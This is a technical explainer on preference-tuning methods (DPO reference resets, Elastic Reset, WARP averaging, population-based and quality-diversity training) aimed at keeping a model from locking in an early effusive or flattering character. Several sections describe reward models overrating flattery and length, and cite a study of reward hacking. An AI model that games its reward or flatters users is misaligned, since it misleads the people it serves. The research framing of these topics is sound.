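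Wolf and colleagues trained some policies that never recovered from an early fault. These may be an exception, although the researchers blame a lack of variety in the answers. Supervised training could test whether a stuck policy has lost its plasticity or only lacks the right samples. If it learned from good example answers as quickly as the SFT model did, it would still have its plasticity.

### Moving the reference model

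A reference reset replaces the reference model with a copy of the current policy and leaves the policy's weights unchanged. Training then no longer keeps the policy close to the SFT model, but the reset does not undo what the policy has already learned.

It can still help a corrective round, because DPO learns less from a comparison as the policy moves away from the reference. Let $\Delta$ be the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. DPO then weights the comparison by

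$$w = \sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}} - \Delta_\theta)\big)$$

Suppose an effusive answer is $e^{50}$ times as likely as a plain one under the reference model, a gap of 0.25 nats per token over 200 tokens, and annotators now prefer the plain answer. At $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's gradient weight on this pair starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.007 by the time the two answers are equally likely under the policy. Yuan, Yu and colleagues, in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, call such comparisons pessimistic pairs and identify this early loss of signal as a weakness of DPO. Resetting the reference to the current policy at that point would restore the weight to 0.5.

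Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, tested two ways of updating the reference model during DPO. A hard update copies the policy into the reference every $\tau$ steps. A soft update blends a share $\alpha$ of the policy's weights into the reference at every step. They hypothesize that once DPO starts lowering the probability of both answers in a pair, the loss flattens, which makes the decline hard to reverse, and that a new reference restores the loss's curvature.

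On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model with SFT, hard updates raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 18.2% with ordinary DPO to 27.7%. The gain was smaller on the version Meta had already tuned, from 40.3% to 42.8%. The DPO figures came from another paper whose set-up the team had replicated, so small differences in training may account for some of the gap.

Updating the reference model too often made results worse. In a summarisation test, a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with updates every 64 steps won 30.4% of comparisons against ordinary DPO and lost 59.6%. With updates every 512 steps, it won 47.4% and lost 42.0%.

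ProRL, a 2025 NVIDIA recipe for long reinforcement learning runs on reasoning tasks, resets the optimiser state together with the reference model. It does this when progress stalls, to stop the KL penalty from outweighing the reward. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way kept improving for more than 2,000 steps.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) tested reference resets on the same summarisation task, with a large reward model as the judge. The table shows how often each model's summaries beat the reference summaries.

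| Model | DPO | DPO, moving reference | GRPO | GRPO, reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 0.5B | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets helped GRPO in three of the four models and made little difference to DPO. In theory, resetting under an unchanging reward is equivalent to lowering $\beta$. But no value of $\beta$ the team tried with a fixed reference matched the resets, so the benefit must come from how training proceeds.

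Ackermann and colleagues attribute the effect to flatness. Faults in a reward model often appear as sharp peaks, where a small change in an answer produces a large change in score. Continuing to train after the reward levels off moves the policy to flatter regions, where the reward model proved more accurate, and the next stage starts from that policy.

This is less reassuring for character, because a reward model that slightly overrates flattery in every answer has a broad error with no sharp peak. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their approach could favour flat but incorrect regions, although they did not observe this. Resets also gave no consistent benefit on more general instructions, scoring 0.5 points above a fixed reference in one model and 0.5 and 3.6 points below it in two others.

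### Going part of the way back

Partial resets are meant to keep some progress while discarding some drift. Elastic Reset, a method from 2023, keeps a second model whose weights are a running average of the policy's. It periodically resets the policy to the averaged weights and the average to the initial model. In tests that included a 7-billion-parameter chatbot for technical questions, the method achieved higher rewards with less drift from the initial model.

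Every new average starts at the initial model, so an early change fades unless current rewards keep reinforcing it. If the average moves halfway to the policy between resets, an eighth of the early change remains after three resets. A trait already present in the initial model would not fade.

Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, combined a moving reference, averaging and a partial return. Each iteration of their method has three steps:

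1. Two or more copies of the starting model train separately against the same reward model, with the prompts in different orders. Each copy's reference is a running average of its own weights, which moves 1% of the way towards the policy at every step.
2. The copies merge into one model.
3. The next iteration starts from a point 30% of the way from the old starting weights to the merged ones.

For two copies, the last two steps are

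$$\theta_{\mathrm{merged}} = \theta_{\mathrm{init}} + \frac{\delta_1 + \delta_2}{2\cos(\Omega/2)}, \qquad \theta_{\mathrm{next}} = (1-\eta)\,\theta_{\mathrm{init}} + \eta\,\theta_{\mathrm{merged}}$$

where $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are the weight changes from the two runs, $\Omega$ is the angle between them, and $\eta = 0.3$. In practice the method merges each layer separately. Ramé and colleagues found that the changes were almost perpendicular. A plain average of two perpendicular changes of equal length is only 71% as long as either one, whereas this formula, called spherical interpolation, preserves the length. It raised rewards more than plain averaging, which mainly brought the model closer to its starting point.

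Google's Gemma 7B went through five iterations of tuning, and the results were compared with those of Mixtral 8x7B, a larger open model. A score of 0.5 means "slightly better" than Mixtral and 1 means "better". One ordinary run with a moving reference averaged 0.07. The five iterations scored 0.13, 0.16, 0.18, 0.16 and 0.17, so the gains stopped after the third.

The third iteration also scored 66.8% on GSM8K arithmetic problems, compared with 55.6% for Google's released Gemma 7B 1.1. The two models differed in more than weight averaging, so this comparison does not isolate its effect.

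### What averaging does to a shared trait

Averaging weakens traits that a single run picked up by chance, but it preserves traits that every run learned. If both weight changes contain the same component that makes answers more effusive, a plain average leaves that component at full size. Spherical interpolation makes it 1.41 times as large when the two changes are perpendicular. Because both runs use the same reward model, they are likely to share any traits it scores too highly.

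Ramé and colleagues compared policies from different iterations at the same KL divergence from the SFT model and found that the third iteration's policy produced longer answers than the first's. They link this to reward models' common tendency to score long text higher. Merging a policy trained with a length penalty and one trained without it shortened the answers and improved the trade-off between reward and KL divergence. Developers can therefore use merging to weaken a trait if the runs differ in that trait.

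How long an early change lasts depends on which weights the method moves back towards. WARP moves back towards the start of the current iteration, which already contains part of the weight change from every earlier iteration. With $\eta = 0.3$, 30% of the first iteration's weight change remains in every later starting point unless further training reverses it. If the method always moved back towards the SFT model, the remaining share would be 30%, then 9%, then 2.7%. Behaviour doesn't change in strict proportion to weights, but moving back towards the SFT model clearly removes more of the early change.

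Ramé and colleagues compared the two destinations and found similar trade-offs between reward and KL divergence. They kept the first because it allowed steady movement away from the SFT model. A developer worried about lock-in has reason to choose the second, the SFT model itself. Returning towards that model may also restore some variety, since two answers to the same prompt became more alike as the policy moved away from it.

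Later work uses separate parts of the method. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba) uses a running average as the reference when training models for reasoning and agent tasks. *Model Soup for Better RLHF* uses the average of two separately trained SFT models as the reference, which lets the policy move further without becoming unstable. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) had already applied averaging to reward models. Google reports that it used improved versions of WARP and WARM to tune Gemma 3 in 2025.

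Wolf and colleagues used WARP's partial return in their repeated rounds, where it helped on average but did not fix the worst policies. *TPMM-DPO* instead averages the policies from all earlier rounds to make the next reference model. It keeps their weights frozen and learns how much each policy should count in the average from how well the merged model separates preferred from rejected answers.

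Without a further constraint, the learned average tended to put nearly all its weight on a single round's policy, and the final model beat the SFT model 63.0% of the time. Adding a term that rewarded spreading the weight raised this to 68.4%, but making the weights nearly equal lowered it to 64.8%. However, because the method learns these weights from preference judgements, it will give the most weight to the most flattering policies if those judgements favour flattery.

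### Four models over two rounds

Population-based training, which Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2017, trains several models in parallel instead of averaging them into one. At intervals, a model that performs badly copies the weights and settings of a better one, randomly changes some of the settings, such as the learning rate, and continues training.

A developer might train four assistants with different characters. After each round, annotators compare the assistants' answers, and the developer replaces the assistant that wins least often with a copy of the one that wins most often.

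| Model | Round one | After copying | Round two | After copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Effusive, 62% | Effusive | 56% | Effusive |
| 2 | Inquisitive, 55% | Inquisitive | 48% | Inquisitive |
| 3 | Plain, 48% | Plain | 38% | Effusive (copy of 4) |
| 4 | Cautious, 35% | Effusive (copy of 1) | 58% | Effusive |

After two rounds, three of the four models descend from model 1. The random changes affect settings such as $\beta$ and are unlikely to bring back the plain or cautious character. If annotators' tastes change in round three, the developer no longer has a plain model to offer them.

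The population would converge even if all four models were equally good and the scores were pure noise. Round one always removes one of the four original lines, and round two removes a second line half the time. If the rounds continue long enough, only one line remains. Population-based training therefore delays convergence but doesn't prevent it. Hornby's remedy for evolutionary programs was to add new candidates throughout the search. Here, that would mean regularly adding fresh copies of the SFT model and training them separately.

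### Keeping the best model of each kind

Quality-diversity search keeps the best candidate of each kind, rather than only the best overall. In MAP-Elites, a well-known version from 2015, the developer chooses a few characteristics and divides their possible values into cells. A new candidate competes only with the one already in its cell, and the search keeps the better of the two.

With one cell for each of the four characters, all four models would survive both rounds. An effusive newcomer could replace model 1 but not model 3, however many comparisons it won. The plain model would still be available in round three, and the developer could keep improving it until then.

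The method protects only the differences that the developer decides to measure. Dividing five traits into three levels each gives 243 cells, far too many to fill each with a separate language model. Judge models also make errors, so a model near a boundary could be placed in the wrong cell and displace a better one. The developer must still choose one model to release, perhaps by asking the same annotators whose habits caused the problem.

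No study seems to have applied population-based training or quality-diversity search to a model's persona or stance over several preference rounds. WARP comes closest. It trained up to five policies in parallel, but in the main experiments it trained them all on the same reward and then merged them. Whether separate populations would prevent premature convergence of character is untested.

Storing old models without training them further provides some of the benefit with less compute. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at the usual 16-bit precision. A developer could keep one checkpoint for each distinct character and have these checkpoints write some of the answers that annotators compare. This would preserve the alternative characters but not improve them.

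### What the options cost

The table compares the amount of policy training over four rounds, in units of one pass through one round's comparisons. The last column shows how many batches of human comparisons each scheme needs.

| Scheme | Policy training | Batches of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Continue one model | 4 | 4 |
| Restart, using only the latest comparisons | 4 | 4 |
| Restart, using all comparisons so far | 10 | 4 |
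| Train two policies per round and merge them | 8 | 4 |
| Train four separate models on their own answers | 16 | 16 |

The amount of training required to restart with pooled data grows with the square of the number of rounds. With periodic RLHF, 4,000 batches of comparisons require ten restarts and 22,000 batches' worth of training. Restarting every 200 batches would raise this to 42,000. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* notes that more frequent updates improve the model but come to require too much compute, so it updates one reward model and one policy continuously. This avoids the repeated training, but the models no longer return regularly to clean weights.

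Weight averaging requires extra training. The main WARP experiment used 66,000 policy training steps over five iterations, about seven times as many as a single run of 9,000. The finished model takes no more compute to run than any other model of its size, whereas a population requires storing and testing every model it keeps.

When annotators can see and dislike a tone, the simplest adequate remedy is probably to restart once, drop the old comparisons about tone and add plain answers from other sources. The more elaborate methods make more sense when the developer doesn't yet know which early trait will turn out to be a mistake.

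### What developers do between rounds

Published recipes often restart training from an earlier model but keep data from previous rounds. In 2022, Anthropic restarted from its SFT model each time it retrained. Meta's Llama 3 paper describes fine-tuning the pretrained model within its six-round process, which suggests that each round started there. But the best model from earlier rounds wrote many of the new training answers, so its habits could return through the data, as the goblin references in OpenAI's models appear to have done. At each stage, Meta also averaged the weights of models trained with different data or settings.

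Llama 2's training shows why a developer might keep old data. Up to the third version of its RLHF model, Meta selected training answers only from the previous version's output. The model improved overall but lost some skills, such as writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions, which it says helped. Reusing old answers could also bring back an earlier version's tone.

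Recent open models, including OLMo 3, often go through a single sequence of different training stages. Developers return to earlier weights only when they build a new version.

Developers also differ on whether to use the KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues note that the developers of GLM-4.5 and OLMo 3 dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards, while Kimi's developers kept it for stability. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, developers who train models to use tools are now bringing back limits on drift. These limits apply to drift from the model that generated the training samples, not from a fixed reference. They can make each update safer, but they don't pull the policy back towards the character it had before tuning.
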